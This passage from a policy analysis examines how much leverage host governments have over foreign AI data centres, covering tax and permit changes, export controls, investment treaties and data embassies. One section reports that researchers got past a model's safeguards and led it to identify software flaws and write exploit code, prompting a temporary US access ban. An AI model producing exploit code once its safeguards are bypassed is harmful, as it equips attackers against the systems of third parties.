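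| Finland | Electricity tax of 0.05 cents per kWh | 2.24 cents from July 2026; promised rebate dropped in September | Yes | Google paused its expansion, then committed €13 billion |
| Malaysia | Cheap electricity and tax breaks | Power bills up 10–14% from July 2025 | Yes | Warned of moving investment; capacity kept growing |
| Texas | Active support from the governor | New grid connections paused in August 2026, new permits in September | Only if they need a new permit or connection | Chevron may delay its decision |
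| Pennsylvania | Fast-track permits | Binding commitments required before permit review from August 2026 | Only if they need a new permit | Too early to tell |
| New York | Ordinary state permits | Permits for large sites paused for at least a year from July 2026 | Only if they need a new permit | Too early to tell |

### Taxes reach old sites, permits reach new ones

The American states more or less spared existing sites and tightened the terms only for new ones, as a government that wants more investment might be expected to do. The four countries did not spare existing sites. Much of the difference comes from the tools they used. An electricity tax or tariff applies to every data centre unless the government exempts older ones, and none of the four did. A permit freeze, by contrast, cannot affect a site that already has all its permits.

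Malaysia's Data Centre Framework of July 2025 covers new projects and expansions of existing ones. An owner that wants to add a hall must therefore deal with the government again, on current terms, even if its original building is exempt.

These cases also cover only governments that changed the terms, not a random sample of hosts, so they cannot show how often governments leave agreements alone. Norway did both, ending the relief in 2023 and refusing to impose a special tax in 2026.

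Vernon's theory implies that a host will treat investors who are stuck worse than those it is still trying to attract, not just that old sites will pay more. The four tax and tariff changes don't fit this, because a new data centre pays the same rate as an old one. One of Malaysia's tax schemes comes closer, because it offers more to new companies, which could still choose another country. AMRO reports that a new company can claim an allowance worth 60% or 100% of its capital spending, while an existing company can claim only 30% or 60%.

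Equal rates also make it difficult to tell where a host's leverage came from. Finland may have been able to raise its tax because Google could not move the Hamina data centre, because Google wanted more of Finland's clean, reliable electricity, or both. If sunk capital had been Finland's only advantage, Google would probably have kept Hamina running and built its next sites elsewhere. Instead it accepted the higher rate on €13 billion of new investment, so Finland's power supply looks like the more important source of leverage. Sweden would fit Vernon's explanation better if its tax discouraged new projects while older sites stayed and paid.

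The Nordic governments also returned data centres to the ordinary tax rate instead of imposing a special charge on them. Companies had good reason to feel misled, especially in Finland, where the government withdrew both the tax relief and its promised replacement. But withdrawing a subsidy is much milder than what Chile did to its copper companies.

### How much did the governments take?

These increases are small compared with the cost of an AI data centre. A 100-megawatt site running at full power all year uses 876 gigawatt-hours of electricity, so Finland's increase costs the owner about €19 million ($22 million) a year. Malaysia's increase is slightly smaller, and Sweden's is roughly 50% larger.

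At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, a new AI site of that size costs about $4.1 billion. Finland's increase is therefore about 0.5% of the investment each year, and Sweden's about 0.8%. In the earlier example, the owner would accept a levy of up to 15% of the investment in the first year before removing its chips. Even when the chips were due for replacement, it would accept about 2.6% a year more than another country charged. If a 100-megawatt site earns what Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate, less than four days' revenue would cover Finland's extra annual tax.

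The burden is heavier for older data centres, which often hold cheaper equipment and earn less for each unit of electricity. Still, a company seems unlikely to abandon a working AI site over any of these changes. So the cases show that governments can take a little more from data centres without driving them away. They don't show whether governments could take anything close to the limits in the formula, because none of these governments has tried.

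The governments may have held back because they expected more investment, which in Thomas and Worrall's model gives a host a reason not to take too much. All four countries had many more data centres on the way. A simpler explanation is that the governments only wanted to end a subsidy or cover the cost of the grid, and weren't trying to take as much of the profits as they could.

Electricity taxes also suit a government that can't see those profits. Johansson and colleagues point out that large data centres usually belong to multinational companies, whose profits are difficult to tax in any one country. The electricity the centres use is metered. But a tax on it doesn't depend on how much the site earns, so a government that wanted a larger share of AI profits would need a different tool.

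### Money, power and water

All seven changes were about electricity, water, public money or the effect of data centres on their neighbours. The opponents of the Finnish tax wanted similar kinds of conditions. The Social Democrats would have kept the low rate for data centres that saved energy, reused waste heat, helped balance the grid and employed researchers. The Greens wanted strict environmental criteria for the rebate.

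American communities negotiate over much the same things before construction. *Want an Animal Shelter?* (Hoplamazian, 2026) describes a $10 million donation from OpenAI, Oracle and other companies for a recreation centre in Saline, Michigan, near a $43 billion data centre. Another developer offered $10,000 to every household in a Pennsylvania township if it could build there for Amazon. Maryland's energy office has advised counties to draw up "wish lists" for developers.

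Norway came closest to asking what happens inside a data centre. Under a Socialist Left Party bill, new sites would have needed a national licence, with requirements on social benefit, waste heat and disclosure of each site's owner and customers. The bill's supporters said local politicians often did not know who the customers were. Parliament rejected the licence in March 2026, according to *New resolutions on data centres from the Norwegian Parliament*, a summary by the law firm Schjødt. Parliament did ask the government to propose a ban on new data centres for cryptocurrency mining.

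That ban would restrict what companies may do with their computers, as would Malaysia's limits on data centres unrelated to AI. These restrictions go beyond financial terms, but both mainly aim to save scarce resources for more valuable uses, which in Malaysia's case means AI. Neither sets any condition on how a developer builds or tests a model.

TikTok has promised to store European users' data in Europe and keep employees in China from seeing the most sensitive parts. This resembles a security term, but Finland did not obtain it by threatening a data centre that TikTok had already built. The promise is part of a €12 billion programme covering TikTok's business across Europe, and the company announced its new Finnish data centre as part of that programme.

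None of these cases included safety terms, but that does not show that a host would fail to get them. Finance ministers, energy regulators and governors led most of the changes, to balance budgets or calm voters worried about their bills. No government asked an AI developer for safety terms and was refused.

The tax cases do show that governments can have practical difficulty finding out what happens inside a data centre. Norwegian officials could not reliably distinguish cryptocurrency miners from other data centres. Sweden's auditors found that the Tax Agency still struggled to establish who had access to the equipment in a data centre, what business it served and how much electricity it used. A government would need to know much more than that to check how a developer was testing its models.

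## What could a host government do to a data centre, and what would it gain?

A host government could do a data centre far more harm than any of these tax rises did, because it controls the permits and the electricity supply and could send in the police. But a company has reason to give way only if it believes the government would carry out its threat, and the harshest measures would also harm the host most.

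The next table lists six measures from mild to severe, with rough costs for a new 100-megawatt AI site. The figures for delay, revenue and electricity sales come from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who modelled an American site.

| Measure | Cost to the company | Cost to the host |
|---|---|---|
| Higher tax or tariff | About $22 million a year for an increase like Finland's | Perhaps some future investment |
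| Delaying an expansion | About $550 million for a year's delay to another 100 megawatts | Tax and electricity sales from the expansion |
| Inspection | Staff time and the risk of leaked secrets | Expert inspectors, who are scarce |
| Cutting power for 1% of the year | Up to $24 million a year | Very little, and the grid benefits |
| Closing the site | Nearly $200 million in revenue a month | Under $10 million a month in electricity sales, plus local services and other investors' trust |
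| Seizing the site | Up to $4.1 billion | Access to new chips, updates and models, plus claims for compensation |

### Taxes, permits, power cuts and inspections

Companies have good reason to believe threats of higher taxes or slower permits, because governments have already carried them out and lost little by doing so. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, a one-year delay costs a site more than either losing typical state tax incentives ($338 million over its life) or a doubling of electricity prices ($441 million). A government can therefore threaten a company more by holding up its second hall than by doubling the price of power for its first. That threat depends little on sunk capital, though, because the company has not built the second hall and could put it in another country.

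A government can also reduce a site's electricity supply without closing it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that the United States and the European Union could fit in about 110 gigawatts of new data centres if the centres could cut their demand on the grid 1% of the time, or 88 hours a year. A 100-megawatt site that lost all its revenue in those hours would lose about $24 million a year, roughly what Finland's tax rise costs, though batteries or rescheduled work would reduce the loss. In a dispute, the host could extend the cuts to 10% of the time, costing the company up to $240 million a year, and still describe them as grid management.

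A site can keep earning money while it is being inspected. The company mainly worries that inspectors might leak its models or its customers' data, while the host has to find inspectors who understand what they are looking at. Some hosts may give up this power in advance. *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Emirati and Saudi proposals for "digital embassies", where foreign governments and companies could keep data and systems under their own national laws. A host that agreed to this would have little right to inspect the data or systems.

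### Closing the site

A closure would hurt the data centre's owner much more than the local electricity supplier. Electricity costs less than 5% of revenue in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' main scenario, so the supplier would lose less than $1 in sales for every $20 the owner lost in revenue. On those figures alone, a government's threat to close the site looks believable.

But the host could lose more than electricity sales. If the site serves the host's own banks, hospitals and public offices, closing it interrupts their work too. A training site, or one that mainly serves customers abroad, is easier to close because most of the harm falls outside the country. Other investors would notice either kind of closure, and their reaction is the main restraint on a government in Thomas and Worrall's model. A county like Loudoun, which depends on data centres for nearly a third of its revenue,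 could hardly afford to close many of them.

A host can also get only so much by threatening closure. In the earlier example of a site that cost 100, five years of surpluses plus the chips' small resale value at the end are worth about 96 to the owner at the start, discounted at 10% a year. If the host closed the site for good, the owner could still remove the equipment and recover its exit value of 50, so it would lose about 46. The largest levies the host could charge over the five years are also worth about 46 at the start, because they too would leave the owner with only the exit value.

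So a company would not give up more to avoid closure, in money or other concessions, than the host could already take in levies. To get more, the host would have to stop the owner from removing the equipment, for example by blocking it at customs. The owner would then stand to lose the whole 96, as it would in a seizure.

### What would a seized site be worth?

After a government took over an oil well, the well still produced oil that any suitable refinery could use. Iraq needed a buyer willing to risk a lawsuit, but nationalisation did not affect the quality of its oil. A data centre, by contrast, needs continuing help from companies abroad to provide computing time and answers from AI models.

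The host could lose the models at once, because a developer that still had remote access could delete them from the site or refuse to let them run. Any copy left behind would soon be out of date. The host would also need software updates and spare parts from suppliers that would probably side with the former owner, or whose own government might forbid them to help. The chips would be the least urgent problem, since they can run for years with few failures, but the host would need new ones within a few years.

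A seized data centre would still be useful to the host because it could run open-weight models, which anyone can download and use without the developer's permission. British and American government testers set one such model, Kimi K3, released in China in July 2026, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5 on average (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity*, 2026). The test measured hacking ability, and Woodward and Rogoyski think the gap may be smaller for general work.

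But a government does not need to seize anything to run open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that equipping a country to run them for government and critical infrastructure would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Seizing a $4 billion AI site would give the government far more capacity than it needed and lead to a dispute over compensation.

The host in the example would also struggle to make more money from a seizure than from a levy. If it ran the site itself, it would have to earn nearly half of what the owner had earned to match the 46 it could collect in levies, and more if it paid compensation or lost other investment. If it sold the equipment, it might get up to 50, but only if buyers paid full price for seized chips. Lawful buyers abroad would probably need an American licence.

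The host's remaining option is to sell the chips illegally. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the grey market in chips is growing faster than governments' ability to contain it. A host might therefore find buyers, though presumably at a discount. Even at full price, it would have an empty building and gain only 4 more than from the levies.

### Washington's control over the chips

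American export law still applies to advanced AI chips after they leave the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the law, can require a licence to move a chip to another country, transfer it to someone else in the same country or change its use. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) quotes BIS guidance that "bona fide" data-centre operators need not stop using or servicing installed chips "until further notice". The wording implies that BIS believes it could order them to stop.

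A host that seized an American data centre could ignore such an order for a while, because American officials could not switch off the chips by withdrawing a licence. But American companies and anyone else who wanted to keep trading with them would have to obey it, so the host would find it hard to get repairs and even harder to get the next generation of chips.

BIS used this power over future chips in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from getting round restrictions on sensitive American technology by using data centres in third countries. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting them abroad.

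Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence from anyone supplying advanced chips who knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model, and applies to the combined total where an operator has linked several sites. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner starts using them for such customers.

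Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The home state, rather than the host, has changed the terms for data centres already built. It can do this without sending anyone to the site, because the owners will want new chips within a few years. The chips' short life therefore gives Washington more leverage over both the host and the owner, and leaves the host with less leverage over the owner.

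The rule also reduces the host's choice of tenants. An owner or host government that falls out with an American tenant can no longer count on replacing it with a large Chinese company. A country like Malaysia therefore has one less option when an American company threatens to leave.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to, or transferred within, Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that people will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction. If the Malaysian government seized an American company's data centre, the site would presumably lose that exemption. The seizure itself might then count as a transfer needing an American licence, which Washington would have good reason to refuse.

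### The conditions in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia accepted American conditions before they received their most advanced chips. In late 2025 the United States approved exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to G42 in Abu Dhabi and to Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. CSIS reports that both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements. G42 had also given up Chinese technology under American pressure.

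Both countries are investing heavily on these terms. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the UAE has put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and that Humain plans to spend more than $100 billion. An agreement with the United States allows the UAE to build a five-gigawatt campus in return for export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. The host is the side with sunk capital in this relationship, so the more the Gulf states spend on buildings and power stations for American chips, the more they would lose if Washington cut off the supply.

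China is the obvious alternative supplier. CSIS noted that China offered less advanced technology with fewer restrictions, and that the Gulf states were still keeping both options open. But China has few chips to spare. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect its production of AI chips in 2026 to be only 1–2% of America's. A host could use the possibility of buying from China to get better conditions from Washington, but it could not fill a five-gigawatt campus with Chinese chips.

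### How Washington cut off Fable 5

The US government can also cut off access to the models themselves, as it did in June 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after the models' release. It required the company to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that day.

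The letter did not explain the government's security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, but still built a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

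Graylin and Rosenwasser point out in *Lawfare* that the United States had never applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips. The US government published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. Customers who used the models through the big cloud companies also lost access, because the order applied to Anthropic, the supplier. Woodward and Rogoyski see the episode as proof that a country without its own leading AI companies can lose access to the best models in days, even if it is an American ally.

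Hosting a data centre would not have helped, because the order depended on who was using the model, wherever the servers were. A French ministry running Fable 5 on chips in Paris would have lost it at the same moment as one using servers in Virginia. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that computing capacity at home protects a country from foreign suppliers who might cut it off in a crisis. That is true only if the country also has a model that nobody abroad can withdraw.

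The episode is weaker evidence of what Washington would do in a dispute with a host government. The order concerned a flaw in a model's safeguards, lasted less than three weeks and left Anthropic's other models available. Still, it showed that Washington has the legal power and can use it within hours. A host government that had just seized an American data centre would give Washington a stronger reason to use that power.

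The US government also obtained safety commitments, which no host government has yet done, and it did not need to threaten a data centre to get them. In a letter that Reuters saw and the German broadcaster DW reported, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the restrictions had ended after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and deal with security risks proactively. Anthropic promised the government early access to its most capable new models for testing, staff to help the testers, and prompt warning of serious ways round its safeguards. Some of these commitments extended earlier cooperation, so the order was not the only reason for them.

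Frequent use of this power would weaken it. The think tank CEPA argues that the ban led European and Asian customers to look for more predictable suppliers, including Chinese ones. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this power with US control of GPS. The United States could deny other countries the use of GPS, so Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite being an ally. They also note that American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which makes long interruptions expensive.

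Open-weight models are the easiest protection, but they may become harder to get. In July the US government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese ones. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of any open models they rely on, and enough computing capacity to run them.

### Could host countries act like OPEC?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that a country or bloc with a meaningful share of the world's AI infrastructure could gain the kind of power that OPEC's members have over energy. They think "even a single-digit share" would probably be enough to do real harm, if the hosts could credibly take it offline.

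Few hosts have as much as 5% of the world's advanced AI computing capacity. By Phillips-Robins and colleagues' own figures, the United States had almost three-quarters of it in 2025 and China had 14%. That left roughly 11% for everyone else, including less than 5% in the European Union. A bloc of these other countries would have needed nearly half of their combined capacity to withhold 5% of the world total. The UAE might come close to 5% alone. If its five-gigawatt campus were finished by 2030, it would account for a little under 5% of the more than 100 gigawatts that Epoch AI expects AI data centres to use worldwide.

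The damage from withholding 5% of capacity would depend on how much spare capacity there was elsewhere. If the world had been using 95% of its capacity or less, the remaining data centres could in principle take over all the work. If it had been using 98%, work equal to 3% of total capacity would go undone. Companies would try to drop the least valuable work first, and might postpone experiments to keep serving paying customers. The threat therefore works only if spare capacity is smaller than the share the hosts withhold. Idle chips that are too old, or too scattered to train a large model, add less to usable spare capacity.

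The high price of short-term contracts in 2026 suggests there is little spare capacity, which supports Phillips-Robins and colleagues' claim for now. The loss could also be much larger for one company than for the industry. Google has about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, so if the missing 5% all belonged to Google, it would lose about a fifth of its capacity. A smaller developer might lose most of its capacity. Its competitors would lose nothing, and those with capacity to rent out could charge more for it.

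The shortage might not last long. If the world's capacity were doubling every year, a 5% loss would return it to its level of about four weeks earlier. Oil production never grew nearly that fast. A host could still do harm in a crisis, when a few weeks mattered, or to a developer racing to finish a new model. To cause lasting damage, it would have to keep the sites closed for months, which would also increase its own losses.

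OPEC's members also had a better reason to hold back supply than host governments do. They owned the oil, so they could sell what they did pump at a higher price and pump the rest later. Unused computing time cannot be saved, and chips lose value while they stand idle. Most hosts do not own the chips, so any higher price would go to data centres in other countries. A host could gain only if the developer or Washington gave in to its demands, and it would have to judge correctly that one of them would give in before it did.

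CSIS adds that oil comes from a particular place, whereas AI depends on several inputs that different countries control, including chips, software, energy and data centres. A host that withheld its data centres would risk the United States withholding chips and models in return, and the United States has more of the inputs that are hard to replace.

### The Iranian strikes on Gulf data centres

In March 2026 Iran struck two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Iran's military also publicly threatened AI infrastructure, including OpenAI's Stargate UAE.

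The attacks weakened the Gulf states' position with companies that had not yet built. Many commercial insurance policies exclude armed conflict, and by one estimate the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. The war also disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah and made it harder to recruit engineers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues gave the UAE a 3.5% lead over the United States in a ranking that does not account for the war, but they also estimated how a short or long war would affect that lead.

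| | No war | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to construction | None | Six months | One year |
| Extra construction cost, excluding computing equipment | None | 10% | 20% |
| Yearly war insurance, as a share of the investment | None | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value compared with an American site | 3.5% higher | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

These estimates are very uncertain, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues stress. But the UAE's lead was small enough for even a short war to remove it. To attract the same investment, the Emirati government would have to pay for the insurance or offer something extra, such as cheaper power.

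The war also reduces what the Gulf states could take from existing sites. In the example, war insurance costing 1% of the investment each year would lower the owner's first-year surplus from 35 to 34, and the largest levy from 15 to 14. At the 5% price that insurers reportedly charged after the fighting began, the largest levy would fall to 10. The owner would also have more reason to move its chips if it thought another strike was likely.

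Because of the war, companies in the Gulf now have to plan for the sudden loss of a site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list backup capacity among the war's costs. An operator that can switch its work to another country after an Iranian missile strike can do the same if the host government orders a shutdown.

The host may have more to lose than its tenants. Because G42 is building Stargate UAE, much of the loss from a strike on that campus would fall on Emirati investors, while OpenAI would need to find computing capacity elsewhere. The UAE also relies on the United States for weapons and military support. CSIS predicted before the war that data centres would tie Washington more closely to the Gulf, as oil once had. Those ties could give the Gulf states a stronger claim to American protection, but their need for that protection would make it harder for them to threaten American companies'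 data centres.

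## What protects the investor?

Lawyers describe the risk to data centres in much the same terms as Vernon. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout* (2026), a law firm's guide for investors, warns that a host government has more practical leverage once the money is committed than it had when competing for the project. Law firms have a commercial reason to stress this danger. Investors can guard against it by relying on international law, contracts that limit the host's authority, help from their home state, or the host's wish for more investment.

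### Investment treaties

More than 2,600 investment treaties are in force, each protecting companies from one member country when they invest in another. Most let a company bring a claim against the host government before an international tribunal instead of the host's own courts, a process called investor-state arbitration. The tribunal normally awards money rather than ordering the government to restore a permit or repeal a law. UNCTAD (2025), the United Nations trade and development body, counts 1,401 known cases.

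Almost all of these treaties require compensation for expropriation. *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration* (Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi, 2026) distinguishes direct expropriation, where the state seizes property or takes legal title to it, from indirect expropriation, where the company keeps its title but loses most of the property's use or value. Compensation is normally the fair market value, so Chile's deduction for "excessive profits" would be hard to defend under a modern treaty. A levy is less likely to count as expropriation. In the earlier example, the owner would still keep more than half of its first-year surplus.

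An owner facing a heavy levy would probably rely on the guarantee of fair and equitable treatment, which about 95% of treaties contain in some form. It protects investors against arbitrary or discriminatory conduct, and often against a government that breaks a specific promise they relied on. The firmest such promise is a stabilisation clause, in which the government agrees to exempt a project from later changes in the law or to compensate the investor if they apply.

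Spain's renewable energy scheme is the closest precedent for a government withdrawing an incentive. In 2007 Spain guaranteed wind and solar producers a fixed price for the life of their plants, and attracted about €13 billion of foreign investment. After the financial crisis it could no longer afford the scheme, and between 2010 and 2014 it replaced the guaranteed prices with lower returns set by the regulator. Investors filed more than fifty claims, worth over $10 billion in total, and have won most of the cases decided so far. According to Quinn Emanuel, investors who had received individual assurances did better than those who relied only on the general law.

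By that standard, the Nordic tax increases would have been hard to challenge. Sweden, Norway and Finland had offered low electricity taxes through general legislation, which their parliaments could change. Finland's promised rebate was also a general policy, and the government dropped it before it took effect. A company with a signed agreement fixing its tax rate would have a much better case.

### General rules and targeted measures

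An investor's claim against a safety rule that applied to every AI developer would probably fail. Lightfoot and colleagues explain that a state may regulate in the public interest if it acts in good faith, follows due process and does not discriminate. They expect claims to fail where a state restricts AI because of a real threat to national security or to people's lives.

But even a general law can be expensive for a government if it destroys an investment. In 2011 Germany brought forward the closure of its nuclear power stations. The Swedish state company Vattenfall claimed €4.3 billion for two of them. Germany settled in 2021 for €1.425 billion, so no tribunal decided whether it had broken the treaty. A rule requiring safety tests would cost an owner much less than closure, since the data centre could keep running.

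A pause on new projects can also lead to a claim if the government has already signed a contract. Ontario suspended offshore wind development after guaranteeing the company Windstream a price for its electricity. A tribunal awarded Windstream C$25.2 million. It found that Ontario had done little to resolve the scientific doubts behind the pause and had left the status of Windstream's project unresolved.

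Tribunals have disagreed about national security as a defence. India cancelled a lease of satellite frequencies to the company Devas, citing security needs, and two groups of investors brought separate claims. White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation* reports that one tribunal rejected India's defence. The other concluded that security concerns accounted for 60% of the decision and reduced the damages. A host government that cited national security to justify AI safety terms could not be sure which approach a tribunal would take.

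Protection against discrimination is also uncertain. In most host countries, a rule for developers of the most advanced models would apply only to foreign companies, because few countries have such a developer of their own. Treaties can forbid neutral-looking rules that fall mainly on foreigners, but the investor has to show that the host treated a domestic company better "in like circumstances", which is hard if the country has no comparable company.

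Lightfoot and colleagues think that a government that made access to the AI models themselves a condition of approval could break a treaty that bans forced technology transfer, even if it called the condition a transparency measure. Most bilateral treaties contain no such ban, but according to *Bilateral Investment Treaties*, a guide from the US International Trade Administration, the more recent American ones do.

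Treaties protect investors most against the tactic that Vernon's theory describes. Suppose that a government cut the power to one data centre until its tenant accepted safety tests, and claimed that the grid needed relief. Quinn Emanuel expects investors' claims to be strongest where a state invokes security selectively, reverses its commitments to a particular project, or uses regulation to force a company to give up control. The government would be less exposed to a claim if it passed a law requiring tests from every developer, but its power to do so would not depend on anyone's sunk capital.

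### Which hosts have a treaty with the United States?

Most of the leading hosts have no treaty under which an American company could bring a claim. The agreements in this table come from UNCTAD's list of US investment agreements, *United States of America*, as of March 2026.

| Host | Agreement with the United States | Can an American company bring a claim under it? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No investment treaty | No |
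| European Union | Treaties with Bulgaria, Croatia, Czechia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Slovakia | Only against those nine countries |
| United Arab Emirates | Framework for official talks, not in force | No |
| Saudi Arabia | Framework for official talks | No |
| Malaysia | Framework for official talks; a 2025 trade agreement not yet in force | No |
| India | No investment treaty | No |
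| Australia | Trade agreement with a chapter on investment | No, because the two governments left out investor-state arbitration |

Sweden, Norway and Finland have no investment treaty with the United States either. So none of the four governments that raised electricity costs for data centres already in operation risked a claim under a US investment treaty. Bahrain, where Amazon has a data centre, does have such a treaty.

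An American company can often use another country's treaty by owning the data centre through a subsidiary in that country. White & Case's *Server wars* says investors can generally arrange protection in almost any jurisdiction. The UAE has signed more than 100 bilateral treaties, according to its Ministry of Finance's *Protection and Promotion of Investments*, so an investor in Abu Dhabi would have many possible countries in which to place the subsidiary.

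This planning has to happen early, because a tribunal may reject a claim if the company moved its ownership when it could already foresee the dispute. Some treaties also exclude subsidiaries that do no real business in the country where they are registered. The method works badly inside the European Union, where courts have been hostile to claims by investors from one member state against another since the Achmea ruling. An American company that owned a Finnish data centre through an Irish subsidiary would probably gain little protection.

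Treaty protection also depends on who owns the site. G42 could not normally use an investment treaty against its own government over Stargate UAE, because these treaties protect foreign investors. A foreign tenant or lender might have a separate claim, since many treaties also cover leases, contracts and loans.

Where no treaty applies, a company can ask the government to accept an arbitration clause in their contract. ICSID (2026), the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, publishes a guide to such clauses. Some countries also offer arbitration in their investment laws. UNCTAD found at least 99 known cases that invoked such a law, including 39 that relied on that law alone.

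No company appears to have brought an investment claim against a government over a data centre. Lightfoot and colleagues list technology cases up to early 2026, and none involves a data centre. WilmerHale's *Data Centers in Dispute* (September 2026) warns that such claims may follow but names none. The data-centre arbitrations in *Server wars* are disputes between companies. In one, a tribunal found that the software firm Blackboard had wrongly withheld more than $29 million from IBM.

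A first claim could come from a dispute like one in Chile, where a data centre partly lost its permits and underwent a major redesign because of environmental concerns. But technology companies may prefer to settle, because few want to sue a government in an important market. Uber notified Colombia of a possible claim in December 2019, after the authorities moved to ban its service. A court lifted the ban a few months later, and Uber never began arbitration.

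### Winning and getting paid

Governments usually pay when they lose. Quinn Emanuel cites an ICSID study of awards up to the end of 2021, which found that states complied voluntarily or settled in about 90% of the damages cases whose outcome was known. Spain is a prominent exception, with unpaid awards that rose from eight to fifteen in a single year, leaving at least $1.3 billion outstanding. Investors can ask courts in other countries to seize a state's property, but only if the state uses it for commercial purposes.

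Arbitration is also slow compared with the life of an AI chip. Huawei began its case against Sweden in January 2022, after Sweden excluded the company's equipment from its 5G mobile network, and the case was still pending in mid-2026. Starting a case can also take months. Shipping Telegraph's *CK Hutchison commences investment treaty arbitration against Panama* reports that Panama took over two of CK Hutchison's port terminals in February 2026 and that CK Hutchison began arbitration in August. A data centre's owner might replace its chips before a tribunal decided the value of the old ones.

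A host government that only wants money has much less reason to impose a levy if it expects to refund it later with interest, because the levy then amounts to a forced loan. The prospect of repayment may be a weaker deterrent to a host that wants an AI developer to change its behaviour, because a developer short of computing capacity cannot wait four years for compensation. A developer that gives in and accepts safety tests may also find it hard to prove a financial loss.

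### Data embassies

A company can also try to limit the host's legal authority before it builds, as the "digital embassies" proposed in the Gulf would do. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* traces the idea to a 2017 agreement that gave Estonia legal control of a data centre in Luxembourg. Estonia keeps copies of important government data there.

Saudi Arabia's version, a draft Global AI Hub Law published in April 2025, would extend the idea to companies. A hub could be a whole data centre or, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025), a physically separate and clearly marked part of one. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) describes three types:

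- **Private hubs**, which a foreign government would run for itself.
- **Extended hubs**, which approved organisations would run under a foreign country's laws, for themselves or for customers.
- **Virtual hubs**, which local service providers would run, with foreign jurisdiction still applying.

The extended hub would suit an AI developer best, because a company could run the site and serve customers from it under American law. Saudi Arabia had not enacted the draft law by May 2026, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*.

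Such an arrangement would protect a company's data better than its profits. Foreign law might prevent Saudi officials from searching the servers, but the site would still depend on Saudi electricity, water and roads. Unless the agreement also covered taxes and power prices, the government could raise either without accessing the data.

The host government could also break its legal promise, as Chile broke its copper contracts. But breaking a promise to a foreign government has worse consequences than breaking one to a company, because it turns a commercial dispute into a diplomatic one. Luxembourg has had little reason to break its promise to Estonia, whose site there holds a small country's records, whereas a Saudi hub might hold billions of dollars' worth of chips.

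A host that adopts this arrangement also gives up much of its authority over safety. If American law governs what happens inside a hub, Saudi Arabia cannot easily impose its own rules on the AI models there. A broad stabilisation clause could have a similar effect, because the host might have to pay compensation before applying a new AI law to the site. Governments can avoid this by excluding safety and security rules from the clause when they sign it.

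### Help from the home state

The US government can raise a company's complaint with the host government. If the two countries have an investment treaty, it can also begin arbitration against the host over what the treaty means. Washington also has stronger means of pressure, including control over chip exports.

The United States can also retaliate through trade. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows the US Trade Representative to impose tariffs on countries whose policies unfairly burden American commerce. In June 2025 Canada dropped a digital services tax that would have fallen mainly on American technology companies, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A government planning a levy on American data centres would have to expect a similar response, whether or not it had a treaty with the United States.

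Political-risk insurance pays a company for losses caused by events such as expropriation, war or a ban on taking money out of the country. Private insurers sell it, as do the US International Development Finance Corporation and the World Bank's Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency. A public insurer that pays a claim usually takes over the company's rights against the host, which then has to deal with the US government or the World Bank. Policies generally exclude ordinary taxes and regulations that apply to everyone, so they would not have covered the Nordic tax increases.

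A company's relations with its own government affect how much help it can expect. White & Case cites a February 2026 report that Trump had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI. A developer in that position could not be confident that Washington would defend it abroad.

### The prospect of further investment

A government that wants more data centres has a reason to keep its promises even where no treaty applies. Quinn Emanuel lists damage to a country's ability to attract foreign investment among the reasons states pay awards. Investors tolerate some disappointments, as Google's new investment in Finland shows, but they would probably react much more strongly to a seizure or a levy aimed at one company.

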